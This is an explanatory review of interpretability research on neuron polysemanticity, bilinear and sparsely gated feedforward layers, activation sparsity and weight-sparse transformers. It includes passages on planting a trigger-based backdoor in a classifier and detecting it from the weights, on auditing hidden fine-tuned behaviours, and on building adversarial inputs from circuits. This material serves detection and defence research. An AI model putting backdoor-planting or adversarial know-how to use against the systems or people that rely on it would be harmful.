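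A polysemantic neuron can be useful in such a circuit because its features are sparse. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars is ambiguous across all possible inputs, but usually only one of its meanings is relevant to a sentence about a car. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, checked this idea by looking at what neurons add to the model's output, as well as what activates them. They confirmed that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, but a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. For example, one neuron promotes the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John.

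Both studies start from individual neurons or chosen tasks. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a model's behaviour small groups of neurons can explain. They searched ten million texts for neurons that repeatedly mattered together in Llama 3.1 8B, then tested each group on new texts. A group passed if removing it substantially changed the prediction, but keeping it and removing nearly all the other neurons in the same layers did not.

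One group of six neurons makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". The six layers that contain these neurons have 86,016 neurons in total. Keeping only those six and four others that are active on many texts left most predictions almost unchanged. Removing any one of the six had almost no effect, because the other five compensated. A researcher who tested these neurons one at a time could wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

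Groups of at most 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of the new texts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. They explained the contribution of twelve or more layers on 3.3% of the texts. Many of the groups did simple things, such as completing common phrases or suppressing a particular word. The method covers only the last position in a text and misses any group that works across several positions, so the true figures could be higher, but the groups it found leave most of the model's behaviour unexplained.

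*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from Goodfire, where Shilov and colleagues did much of their work, goes further and calls neurons sparse, predictable and easy to describe. According to a summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), one of its arguments is that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model raised the loss by only 2.9%. This partly answers the objection that a neuron's strongest activations reveal little about the rest of its behaviour. However, developers choose between activation functions over differences of about 1%, so 2.9% is not negligible.

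In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay presented as a working hypothesis, Cammarata disputes the original evidence for superposition. The neuron that responded to cats and cars came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the architecture. When the network had the same size and training data but included later improvements designed to help deep networks learn, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

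If others confirm this, ordinary design choices can affect interpretability far more than SoLU did. Confirmation would not refute the four-feature argument, because a neuron can be easy to interpret without responding to exactly one feature. Cammarata believes many neurons combine related patterns, which a person can understand even though a strict measure would count the neurons as polysemantic.

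Neurons already have some practical uses in safety work. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons to detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in a model through fine-tuning. Such uses don't require a complete account of the model. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from pursuing such an account towards safety work that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

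## Feedforward layers without an elementwise activation

Researchers can observe a neuron's value directly, but working out from the weights why the neuron takes that value is much harder, because the activation function transforms each weighted sum nonlinearly and separately. Some designs therefore omit the elementwise activation function and get their nonlinearity by multiplying linear functions of the input together, by selecting which neurons to use, or both.

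### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer multiplies the outputs of two weight matrices entry by entry:

$$g(x)=(Wx)\odot(Vx).$$

A third matrix then maps these values to the layer's output. The layer is a SwiGLU layer without the SiLU. Doubling the input quadruples the output, so the layer isn't linear.

Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, made the case for such layers by rewriting an ordinary layer as

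$$\sigma(Wx)=m(x)\odot Wx,\qquad m(x)_i=\frac{\sigma\big((Wx)_i\big)}{(Wx)_i}.$$

With ReLU, $m(x)$ is a list of ones and zeros that switches neurons on and off. In general, we can find this list only by running the layer on $x$, which doesn't explain how the input's features determine it. In a bilinear layer, the multiplier is $Vx$, a linear function that we can read directly from the weights.

Sharkey also wrote out the full formula for a one-layer transformer with attention and a bilinear layer. An earlier mathematical framework for transformers left out the feedforward layers, which hold about two thirds of the parameters, because their activation functions made them too hard to analyse. In Sharkey's formula, each product has two factors, and each factor comes either directly from the current token or through an attention head, which gives four kinds of term.

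### Reading a layer through its eigenvectors

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, turned this idea into a method. A single neuron with weights $w$ and $v$ computes

$$(w\cdot x)(v\cdot x)=x^\top(wv^\top)x,$$

which is a quadratic form, a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs. Take $w=(1,1)$ and $v=(1,-1)$:

$$(x_1+x_2)(x_1-x_2)=x_1^2-x_2^2,\qquad wv^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

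The two off-diagonal entries both multiply $x_1x_2$, so they cancel. Averaging the matrix with its transpose removes them without changing the function:

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix has eigenvalues 1 and −1, with eigenvectors along the two input axes. The neuron's output therefore increases with the square of $x_1$ and decreases with the square of $x_2$. For the input (3, 2), the neuron computes 5 × 1 = 5, which equals 3² − 2².

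The same method works for any direction in the layer's output. Adding up the matrices of all the neurons, weighted by their effect on that direction, gives one symmetric matrix $Q$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and eigenvectors $e_i$, and the output is

$$x^\top Qx=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(e_i\cdot x)^2.$$

No term mixes two eigenvectors, so each contributes independently, and the largest eigenvalues show which matter most.

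The result doesn't depend on how the layer splits the computation among its neurons. Two neurons that compute $x_1\cdot x_1$ and $x_2\cdot x_2$, with output weights of 1 and −1, give the same $Q$ as the single neuron above. So a researcher can interpret the layer even if its neurons are polysemantic. But the eigenvectors may be polysemantic too. They are always at right angles to each other, which Pearce and colleagues expect to limit how meaningful they are when many eigenvalues are large.

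### Image classifiers

Pearce and colleagues trained networks with one bilinear layer on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and computed $Q$ for each class score. Only a small fraction of its eigenvalues were far from zero. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal stroke at the top in different positions, and the next two detect the bottom part. Negative eigenvectors detect signs of other digits, such as an upward curve at the top right. Keeping only a few eigenvectors lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. Separate training runs produced similar leading eigenvectors.

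These clear patterns depended on training as well as architecture. Without regularization, the eigenvectors focused on stray pixels near the edge of the image. Adding noise to the training images made the eigenvectors look more like parts of digits.

Another experiment used a task with a known answer, taken from a public interpretability challenge. The network had to label an image "true" if it resembled a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on this task and found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector showed the hidden picture. Earlier researchers had solved the challenge with several methods, but they needed the dataset and a hint. This comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because the method doesn't work on the challenge's original network. The task also suits a quadratic layer unusually well, since squaring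 gives the same result for a pattern and its negative.

### Adversarial examples from the weights alone

PGD needs to run the network to find an adversarial example. Pearce and colleagues instead calculated a mask from the weights and added the same mask to every image. To make the network see a 3, the mask should strongly activate one of that digit's eigenvectors. But eigenvectors for different digits overlap, so adding the eigenvector itself could activate others as well. They therefore calculated a mask $m_i$ that satisfies

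$$m_i\cdot e_i=1,\qquad m_i\cdot e_j=0\ \text{ for the other leading eigenvectors } e_j.$$

Suppose the target eigenvector is (1, 0) and another is (0.6, 0.8). The mask (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with the target and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 with the other. A mask can look quite different from its target eigenvector, and the masks for the digit 3 did not resemble a 3.

The masks reduced accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and the network more often mistook other digits for a 3. For a network trained without noise, the researchers built a mask that changed only pixels at the outer edge, which are active in fewer than 1% of images. The eigenvectors showed that the network had overfitted to these pixels.

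The masks confirm that the eigenvectors affect the network's decisions, but not that bilinear layers make a network more robust, because Pearce and colleagues did not compare bilinear and ReLU networks under the same attack and perturbation limit. The gradient of a bilinear output is $2Qx$, which grows with the input, so the layer has no finite Lipschitz constant unless its inputs are bounded. The certificates for 1-Lipschitz networks therefore don't apply to it directly.

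### A negation circuit in a language model

Each output direction in an image classifier corresponds to a known class, but most directions inside a language model have no such label. Pearce and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the inputs and outputs of the feedforward layers, then used the weights to work out how input features combine into output features. Their main language model had six layers and 33 million parameters and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

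One output feature raises the probability of positive words such as "good" and "safe" after a negation such as "not". It becomes active when the layer receives both a negation feature and a feature that would otherwise favour negative words such as "bad". A bilinear layer can detect both by multiplying their strengths, $a$ and $b$, and this product can be written as $ab = \tfrac14(a+b)^2 - \tfrac14(a-b)^2$. If only one feature is present at strength 1, the two squared terms cancel. If both are, the result is 1 − 0 = 1. The trained layer had this structure, with one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative eigenvalue (−0.66). An approximation from just these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activations.

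Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit. In a broader test on three models with up to 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors were enough to approximate most features with a correlation above 0.75, measured only on inputs where the feature was active.

The result also depends heavily on the autoencoder. When the researchers trained one 16 times longer, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although the reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. In language models, the method therefore needs both the weights and features that researchers have already found with data, and any flaws in those features affect its results.

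### What bilinear layers cost

Pearce and colleagues compared three versions of a model with about 30 million parameters, including one with ReGLU, which gates with ReLU instead of SiLU:

| Comparison | Loss, bilinear | Loss, ReGLU | Loss, SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of passes through the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

With the same data, the bilinear model's loss was 1.2% higher than the SwiGLU model's, and the SwiGLU model could reach the bilinear model's final loss in 6% fewer passes. With the same training time, the gap almost disappeared because the bilinear layer was faster, but better software for SwiGLU could widen it again.

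In a larger test, Riggs (2026, *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*) trained language models with 500 million parameters. Versions with both bilinear attention and bilinear layers needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss. Because of several caveats, Riggs gives a range from 15% worse to 10% better.

Developers may also be able to convert an existing model. Gradually lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0 in $x\cdot\text{sigmoid}(\beta x)$ turns SiLU into $x/2$, which makes a SwiGLU layer bilinear. Pearce and colleagues did this while training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 120 million tokens, and then trained it on another 280 million. Its loss ended about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that kept SwiGLU and received the same extra training. The gap was still shrinking, and they had tried only one schedule.

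### Sparsely gated linear neurons

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, combines multiplication with selection. The design is a mixture of experts in which each expert is a single neuron without an activation function, and the layer computes

$$\sum_{i\in S(z)}g_i\,(w^{\text{in}}_i\cdot z)\,w^{\text{out}}_i,$$

where $z$ is the layer's input, $g_i$ the score that a gating network gives neuron $i$, and $S(z)$ the set of eight neurons with the highest scores. If a selected neuron has a score of 2 and its weighted sum is 3, it adds 6 times its output vector. The full layer adds up 16 channels, each with its own neurons, so it uses 128 neurons per token.

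Scoring every neuron separately would take a lot of computation, so the gating network arranges them in a grid. With 10,000 neurons in a channel, it computes 100 scores for the rows and 100 for the columns, and a neuron's score is the sum of the two. The eight highest-scoring neurons must lie where the eight highest-scoring rows and columns cross, so the network compares only 64 sums. In the largest models, fewer than 0.1% of the feedforward parameters are active for each token.

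Schug describes the layer as linear once the gating scores are fixed, but each score is a linear function of the input. So while the selection stays the same, a neuron multiplies two linear functions, as in a bilinear layer. When the selection changes, the output can jump. Similar jumps masked the gradient in k-winners-take-all, so testing this design's robustness would require an attack that does not rely on the raw gradient, and Schug did not run such a test.

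Schug compared the new layer with four alternatives by training language models with up to 4 billion parameters on four computing budgets, from $10^{17}$ to $6\times10^{18}$ operations. The alternatives were ordinary GELU layers, SwiGLU layers, a mixture of 16 large experts, and PEER, an earlier design with single-neuron experts that do have an activation function. Schug measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better. Schug reports in the abstract that the new layer improved perplexity across the budgets, but more cautiously calls it "competitive" in the main text.

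Adding an activation function to the neurons made the model worse. Schug tested this at the largest budget with models of 1.2 billion parameters:

| Version | Test perplexity |
|---|---|
| No activation function | 18.19 |
| No activation function, PEER's gating network | 18.30 |
| SiLU | 20.64 |
| GELU | 20.84 |
| ReLU | 21.09 |

The increase from 18.19 to 20.64 corresponds to a rise in loss of about 0.13, which is large for a comparison between feedforward layers. Schug concludes that selecting neurons provides enough nonlinearity, though multiplying by the scores also provides some. An activation function such as ReLU may do harm here because it removes the output of neurons that the gating network has already selected.

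The comparison used equal numbers of operations, but training times could still differ because current chips are much better suited to large dense matrices than to scattered neurons. Even the largest compute budget was small. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, TinyLlama's original training on 3 trillion tokens took about 3,000 times as much computation.

For the interpretability experiments, Schug used a much smaller, four-layer model trained on TinyStories. The list of gating scores shows which combination of neurons processed a token, so Schug searched for tokens with similar lists. For "dog" in a new story, the closest matches included "kitten", "bunny" and "mouse". The name "Max" matched other names, but for "wore" even the closest matches had quite different lists and no clear connection to the word.

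The scores also influenced what the model recalled. Schug used prompts such as "The turtle was", which the model should complete with "slow", and replaced the scores with those from a prompt about a different noun. This moved the prediction moderately towards the other noun's adjective. Replacing the scores at the noun had a stronger effect than replacing them at the last word, and replacing them in all four layers had a much stronger effect than replacing them in any single layer.

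These experiments show that similar contexts use similar combinations of neurons, but they do not show what any single neuron means. Ordinary networks also tend to represent related words in similar ways, and Schug did not test whether searching the neurons of a SwiGLU model would find equally good matches.

### How gating and routing move a computation

Gating and selection can also change where in a network a computation takes place. Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, trained single-layer transformers on three tasks: adding 7 to a three-digit number, adding two numbers modulo 113, and counting how often each symbol appears in a list. They compared an ordinary feedforward layer, a gated one, a mixture of four experts that used one per token, and a mixture of four gated experts. All four had nearly the same number of parameters.

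To see how much work attention was doing, they removed the feedforward layer from the trained network and measured its accuracy when adding 7. To see how readable the neurons were, they used modular addition, which such networks solve with waves of particular frequencies. A neuron's concentration is the share of its variation that comes from its strongest frequency. They also measured concentration along the principal direction, the direction in which the layer's values vary most:

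| Feedforward layer | Accuracy after removing it | Concentration in single neurons | Concentration in the principal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.9% | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Gated | 9.7% | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Experts | 44.3% | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Gated experts | 41.7% | 0.16 | 0.46 |

Gating halved the concentration in single neurons, but the waves were still present in directions that combine many neurons. Multiplying two waves of different frequencies helps to explain this:

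$$\cos(\alpha s)\cos(\beta s)=\tfrac12\cos\big((\alpha-\beta)s\big)+\tfrac12\cos\big((\alpha+\beta)s\big).$$

The product of a neuron's two weighted sums can contain two waves even if each sum follows a single wave. In one gated network, the concentration was 0.36 and 0.37 for the two weighted sums but 0.22 for their product. Smithline and Mascioli also applied the bilinear method to the weights of their gated layers, ignoring the activation function in the gate, and recovered much of the wave structure.

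The effect may be weaker in language models. Llama 3.1 8B has gated layers, yet Arora and colleagues found that about 200 of its neurons could account for a choice of verb.

Experts, by contrast, left single neurons readable but moved part of the computation into attention. Some of this shift came from giving each token fewer neurons, since accuracy was 23.7% after removing an ordinary layer as narrow as one expert. Most of the rest came from dividing tokens between experts. Learning how to divide them made no significant difference, with accuracy at 49.1% for a fixed random assignment and 44.3% for a learned one. When each token used two experts instead of one, accuracy fell to 18.7%.

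The shift depended on whether attention could perform the task. On modular addition, removing the expert layer left only 7.5% accuracy, compared with 1.3% after removing the ordinary layer. On counting, removing any of the four layers reduced accuracy to roughly chance.

By contrast, the choice between SiLU and GELU hardly mattered. Accuracy after removing the feedforward layer differed less between the two than between training runs, and the concentration in the gated layer's neurons was 0.17 with both. The main exception was that one of five gated networks with SiLU failed to learn modular addition.

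Smithline and Mascioli do not claim that these effects would be the same size in large language models. But their results suggest caution about the finding that neurons in experts are less polysemantic. If the experts do less of the computation, their neurons may be easier to interpret partly because attention does more of it.

### Stacked layers

One bilinear layer computes products of two inputs, and a second multiplies those products together, so a stack of $L$ layers computes a polynomial of degree up to $2^L$. With 4,096 inputs, a single output has about 8.4 million distinct coefficients after one layer and about 12 trillion after two. A commenter on Riggs's post points out that methods that write out every term fail because of this exponential growth.

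*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to analyse a stack of bilinear layers without writing out the polynomial. The method ranks the directions between each pair of layers by how much they contribute to the whole network's function. In a network with three bilinear layers that classified photographs of house numbers with about 85% accuracy, removing the lowest-ranked 70% of the directions did not reduce accuracy.

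Analysing one layer at a time misses this structure. The following figures give the effective number of dimensions at each point in the network, counting weak dimensions only partly:

| Method | After the input matrix | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer at a time | 83.4 | 165.9 | 100.5 | 229.2 |
| The whole network | 2.1 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 5.7 |

The network was simple mainly because its first two layers did little multiplication. About 90% of the strength of their interactions involved a constant input, so the layers were almost linear. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the image, where they looked like digits. A three-layer network was only 1.6 points more accurate than a single layer, so the task may not have required much depth. The researchers expect deeper models with complex interactions between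 layers to be harder to interpret. Their networks were 1.5 to 2.2 points less accurate than ReLU networks at every depth from one to four layers.

Errors in an explanation can grow from layer to layer. If a simplified account of one layer overstates a value by 10%, squaring that value makes the error 21%, and squaring it three times makes the error 114%. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) sets out a condition under which explanations of the parts add up to an explanation of the whole, which requires each explanation to reproduce its part's function faithfully. Two eigenvectors with a correlation of 0.75 fall well short of this condition. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) similarly notes that the behaviour of an autoencoder feature in isolation does not determine its role in the network.

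Researchers can compare two stacks without explaining either one. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, calculate from the weights how similar two networks' functions are. The similarity is 1 only if the functions are identical up to a positive factor, though the networks' neurons can differ. The calculation goes layer by layer, which avoids the explosion in the number of terms. It requires every part of each network to be a polynomial, which rules out standard attention and ordinary activation functions.

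They used this measure to detect a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. They continued training a house-number classifier on data in which every image marked with a small black diamond was labelled 9. The network then classified 96% of images with the diamond as 9, while its accuracy on other images did not reveal the change. They scored each measure by how clearly it separated versions of the network from before and after the backdoor was added. Comparing outputs on ordinary images scored 0.09, and comparing the weights directly scored 0.15. The new measure scored 0.24 for the whole network and 0.43 for the part that computes the score for 9.

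Comparing outputs on images with the diamond scored 0.62, but this requires knowing the trigger. The new measure works without that knowledge but requires an earlier version of the network without the backdoor. The classifier also had only one bilinear layer, and the study's language model had two attention layers and no feedforward layers. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence that a network had changed was stronger than their evidence about which components were responsible.

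Few researchers have worked on such methods. *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, an August 2026 survey, counts only three substantive works that use them for interpretability. No one appears to have explained a behaviour that spans many bilinear layers of a language model using only the model's weights.

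## Sparse activations and sparse weights in language models, and their cost

Bilinear layers have simpler arithmetic than ordinary ones, but nearly every neuron still contributes to every token. Other designs give researchers less to examine by keeping most neurons at zero on any given token or by fixing most weights at zero. Inactive neurons can save computation, and some developers choose an activation function for that reason. Sparse weights have so far required far more computation than dense ones.

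### What SwiGLU gained over ReLU

Early transformers used ReLU, many later ones used GELU, and gated layers such as SwiGLU then replaced both. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, measured the gain by training eight versions of one transformer to fill in missing stretches of text. A gated layer has three matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons per layer from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep parameters and computation equal. These are the losses on new text:

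| Function | Ordinary layer | Gated layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | not tested | 1.648 (bilinear) |
| Sigmoid | not tested | 1.663 |
| ReLU | 1.677 | 1.645 (ReGLU) |
| GELU | 1.679 | 1.633 (GeGLU) |
| SiLU | 1.683 | 1.636 (SwiGLU) |

SwiGLU's loss was 0.041 (2.4%) lower than ReLU's. Adding gating while keeping ReLU (ReGLU) accounts for 0.032 of that difference. The remaining 0.009 could be chance, because Shazeer trained each full-length model only once, and in shorter runs, repeated four times, the standard deviation was between 0.003 and 0.010. In layers without gating, the smooth functions did no better than ReLU, so smoothness mattered far less here than in adversarial training.

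Shazeer offered no explanation for the gain and credited "divine benevolence". According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), the theoretical reasons are still poorly understood.

### Skipping inactive neurons

ReLU's advantage is that it outputs exact zeros. In a feedforward layer, each neuron's value multiplies one row of the final matrix. If the value is zero, the computer can skip that row.

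*ReLU Strikes Back* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2023) found that more than 90% of neuron values were zero in every layer of OPT, a family of language models with ReLU. Skipping the zeros cut the computation per token by 32%, from 6.6 to 4.5 billion operations. The saving is much smaller than the share of zeros because the model must still compute every neuron's weighted sum to determine which values are zero, and attention takes computation too.

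Mirzadeh and colleagues also trained models with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch using ReLU, GELU and SiLU. The models performed very similarly, and they concluded that slightly longer training would close any small gap. OPT's layers have no gate, so this finding agrees with Shazeer's results for ordinary layers.

They then converted existing models by replacing the activation function with ReLU and training for another 30 billion tokens. A second version added ReLUs after the normalization layers, so that the inputs to other matrices also contained many zeros:

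| Model | Version | Neuron values at zero | Operations per token | Average accuracy on nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | Original (GELU) | 1% | 6.6 billion | 66.8% |
| Falcon 7B | ReLU | 94% | 4.1 billion | 65.2% |
| Falcon 7B | ReLU in more places | 95% | 2.2 billion | 64.8% |
| Llama 7B | Original (SwiGLU) | 0% | 6.6 billion | 68.4% |
| Llama 7B | ReLU | 62% | 4.8 billion | 67.1% |
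| Llama 7B | ReLU in more places | 65% | 2.9 billion | 66.4% |

The conversions cut computation by 27% to 67% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2 percentage points. Mirzadeh and colleagues expected further training to narrow the accuracy gap.

A model can often do without neurons whose activations are small but not exactly zero. In *ReLU² Wins*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) counted a neuron as inactive if its contribution to the layer's output was below a threshold. By this definition, even Llama 2 7B, which uses SwiGLU, could skip 70% of its neurons and lose only about 1% in performance. Skipping 95% lowered performance by more than 5%.

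Zhang, Song and colleagues trained language models with four activation functions and found that squared ReLU gave the best trade-off between performance and sparsity. It performed about as well as SwiGLU, and skipping nearly 90% of its neurons lowered performance by less than 0.1%. Squaring probably helps because it widens the gap between strongly and weakly active neurons. For example, values of 2 and 0.1 become 4 and 0.01, so their ratio rises from 20 to 400. They also found that inactive neurons were easier to predict with ReLU or squared ReLU than with the other two functions. Predicting them lets a model skip their weighted sums as well.

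Some designs fix the number of active neurons. *Q-Sparse* (2024) uses a squared-ReLU gate and keeps only the $k$ largest values. This is inefficient on GPUs when they process several texts at once, so one variant divides the values into blocks and keeps the same number in each.

Nvidia's models now use squared ReLU. *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes a model with 31.6 billion parameters that uses 3.2 billion of them for each token. Each expert layer uses six of its 128 selectable experts, plus two that are always active. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the newer Lightning model started from the weights of Nemotron 3 Nano, so it presumably uses squared ReLU too.

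These models already skip about 90% of their parameters by running only the chosen experts. Zeros inside those experts could save more, but the efficiency gains Nvidia highlights for the 3.5 models come from other techniques, such as drafting several tokens at once and storing numbers at low precision.

### How sparse is sparse enough to read?

A neuron that is inactive on most tokens can save computation, but it is interpretable only if the things that activate it are related. A neuron that is zero on 97% of tokens can still respond to cats, cars and paws on the other 3%. In a layer of 10,000 such neurons, about 300 are active at once, which is enough for the network to spread features over several neurons.

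*Sparse Transformer* measured how much further sparsity has to go. Its five-layer models learned from TinyStories, and all of them used ReLU. In the main model, each feedforward layer had 8,192 neurons and kept only the eight largest values for each token, about 0.1%. The last column gives the share of new texts for which a language model's description of a neuron correctly predicted whether the neuron would be active, averaged over 100 neurons. Guessing would be right half the time:

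| Feedforward layer | Neurons | Active per token | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 256 | no limit | 56.5% |
| ReLU, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | no limit | 60.5% |
| ReLU, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | no limit | 66.7% |
| ReLU, then the eight largest values | 8,192 | 8 | 86.6% |

The zeros that ReLU produces by itself were therefore not enough to make neurons readable. Extra width helped a little, and the strict limit on active neurons helped much more. Since every model used ReLU, the experiment doesn't show whether ReLU neurons are more readable than GELU or SwiGLU neurons. One reason to expect a difference is that ReLU never reverses the order of its inputs, whereas GELU reverses the order of some negative inputs.

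The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the ordinary model with the same loss. *Sparse Transformer* presents the cost more favourably, using a formula fitted to its 35 models:

$$L=1.696\,M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015},$$

where $K$ is the number of active neurons and $M$ the number of neurons divided by 256. By this formula, going from 64 active neurons to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and 2.3 times as many neurons would make up for it. But a model with 64 active neurons is already sparse. The factor of eight is the relevant one for a developer who starts from an ordinary model.

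The sparse model also has to compute all 8,192 weighted sums before it can choose the top eight. Even if it then skips the remaining neurons, its feedforward layers perform about four times as many multiplications as the ordinary model's. Mixture-of-experts designs might provide the extra width with less computation, but these experiments did not test that.

In return, small groups of neurons could explain individual predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Keeping only 11 of the model's roughly 41,000 neurons and setting the rest to zero was enough to preserve 95% of that probability. Some of the 11 responded to particular words, others to hunger or named characters, and those in later layers raised the probability of "eat". Reversing the hunger neuron and making it five times as strong lowered the probability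 of "eat" and raised that of unrelated verbs such as "spin". In 14 of 15 further examples, at most 50 neurons were enough to preserve 95% of the probability, and the median was 12.

A developer could instead train an ordinary model and look for sparse features afterwards. *Sparse Transformer* tested how well such methods recover known neurons by training a sparse autoencoder on the output of one sparse layer and comparing each neuron's output direction with the closest feature. The average cosine similarity was 0.465, compared with 0.709 for a transcoder, which also learns from the layer's input. Features that don't match the neurons could still be readable, but they would not describe the steps the model takes.

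### Setting most weights to zero

Even when few neurons are active, each neuron is still connected to every dimension of the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published in November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI removed most of these connections. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few residual dimensions, so the network can't easily spread a concept over many of them.

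The models still use GELU. They also keep only the largest quarter of the activation values at each point in the network, which is a mild limit, but most of the change is in the weights.

After each training update, the procedure keeps the weights with the largest magnitudes in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix may keep two of its four weights and an update produces 0.80, −0.50, 0.30 and 0.05, the first two stay and the others become zero. A zeroed weight still receives updates, and it returns if a single update makes its magnitude larger than that of one of the kept weights. Training starts with all the weights and gradually lowers the number kept over the first half. The gradual reduction made training easier, though schedules that removed most of the weights within the first few steps reached a similar final loss.

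To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of Python code. They gave every neuron and other internal channel an on-off switch and trained the switches to keep the model accurate with as few parts as possible. They used a surrogate gradient for this, as researchers do for spiking networks. Switched-off parts stay at their average value. The search stops at a loss of 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86% for the correct answer.

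### A circuit that closes a string

Python code can open a string with a single or double quotation mark, and the closing mark must match. One sparse model picks the matching mark in two steps, using 12 parts and nine connections.

First, two neurons in the earliest feedforward layer process the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both single and double quotes, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the type of quote.

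An attention head then moves this information to the end of the string. The head takes a weighted average of values from earlier tokens, $\sum_t a_tv_t$, where the first neuron determines the weights $a_t$ and the second provides the values $v_t$. If the opening mark receives a weight of 0.95 and the other tokens have values near zero, the head outputs about 0.95 when the opening mark is double and about −0.95 when it is single. A positive output makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative output makes it predict a single mark.

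The circuit's main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues therefore thought that someone could find such a circuit without knowing the task in advance. Other circuits were harder to separate. For example, the parts of one that counts brackets have hundreds of other connections. Some, but not all, of the parts the researchers examined had a single meaning across all the training data.

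### Adversarial inputs from a circuit

The bracket circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

This method can mistake a long nested list for a flat one, because the average falls as the number of tokens grows. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40, which is less than the 0.1 that a single open bracket gives among 10. Gao and colleagues confirmed that long lists made the complete model close nested lists incorrectly. They also made it close a flat list as if it were nested by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before the list.

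Long lists also fooled dense models of similar ability, so sparse weights did not cause the weakness. They made it much easier to find but did not prevent it.

The attack doesn't show whether the choice of activation function makes a language model more robust. Shazeer compared functions by their loss and benchmark scores, which don't measure resistance to adversarial prompts. The earlier experiment that added ReLUs to Llama 2 during fine-tuning measured unsafe responses, but without an attack. Anyone who tests a model that keeps only its largest values would also have to check for gradient masking, as with k-winners-take-all.

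### Circuit size, scale and computing cost

Gao and colleagues found that, on average across their tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Disabling a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on the task, so the model did depend on that circuit.

Making a model of fixed size sparser gave smaller circuits but a higher loss. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same gave smaller circuits and a lower loss, because those weights could be placed in more positions and each neuron had fewer of them. Training on more data lowered the loss but generally made circuits larger. The researchers had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. By comparison, Nemotron 3 Nano uses 3.2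 billion parameters for each token.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. The zeros don't save computation because they are scattered irregularly. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units designed for dense matrices perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Training also computes a gradient for every weight, including those at zero.

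Better software could make sparse models more efficient, but Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match dense ones, even on specialised chips. They hope to build sparse models at the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020, and use the results to learn which circuits to look for in stronger models. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the inefficiency a "terrible cost" but values sparse weights as a simple way to make the parts of a model interact sparsely and without interference.

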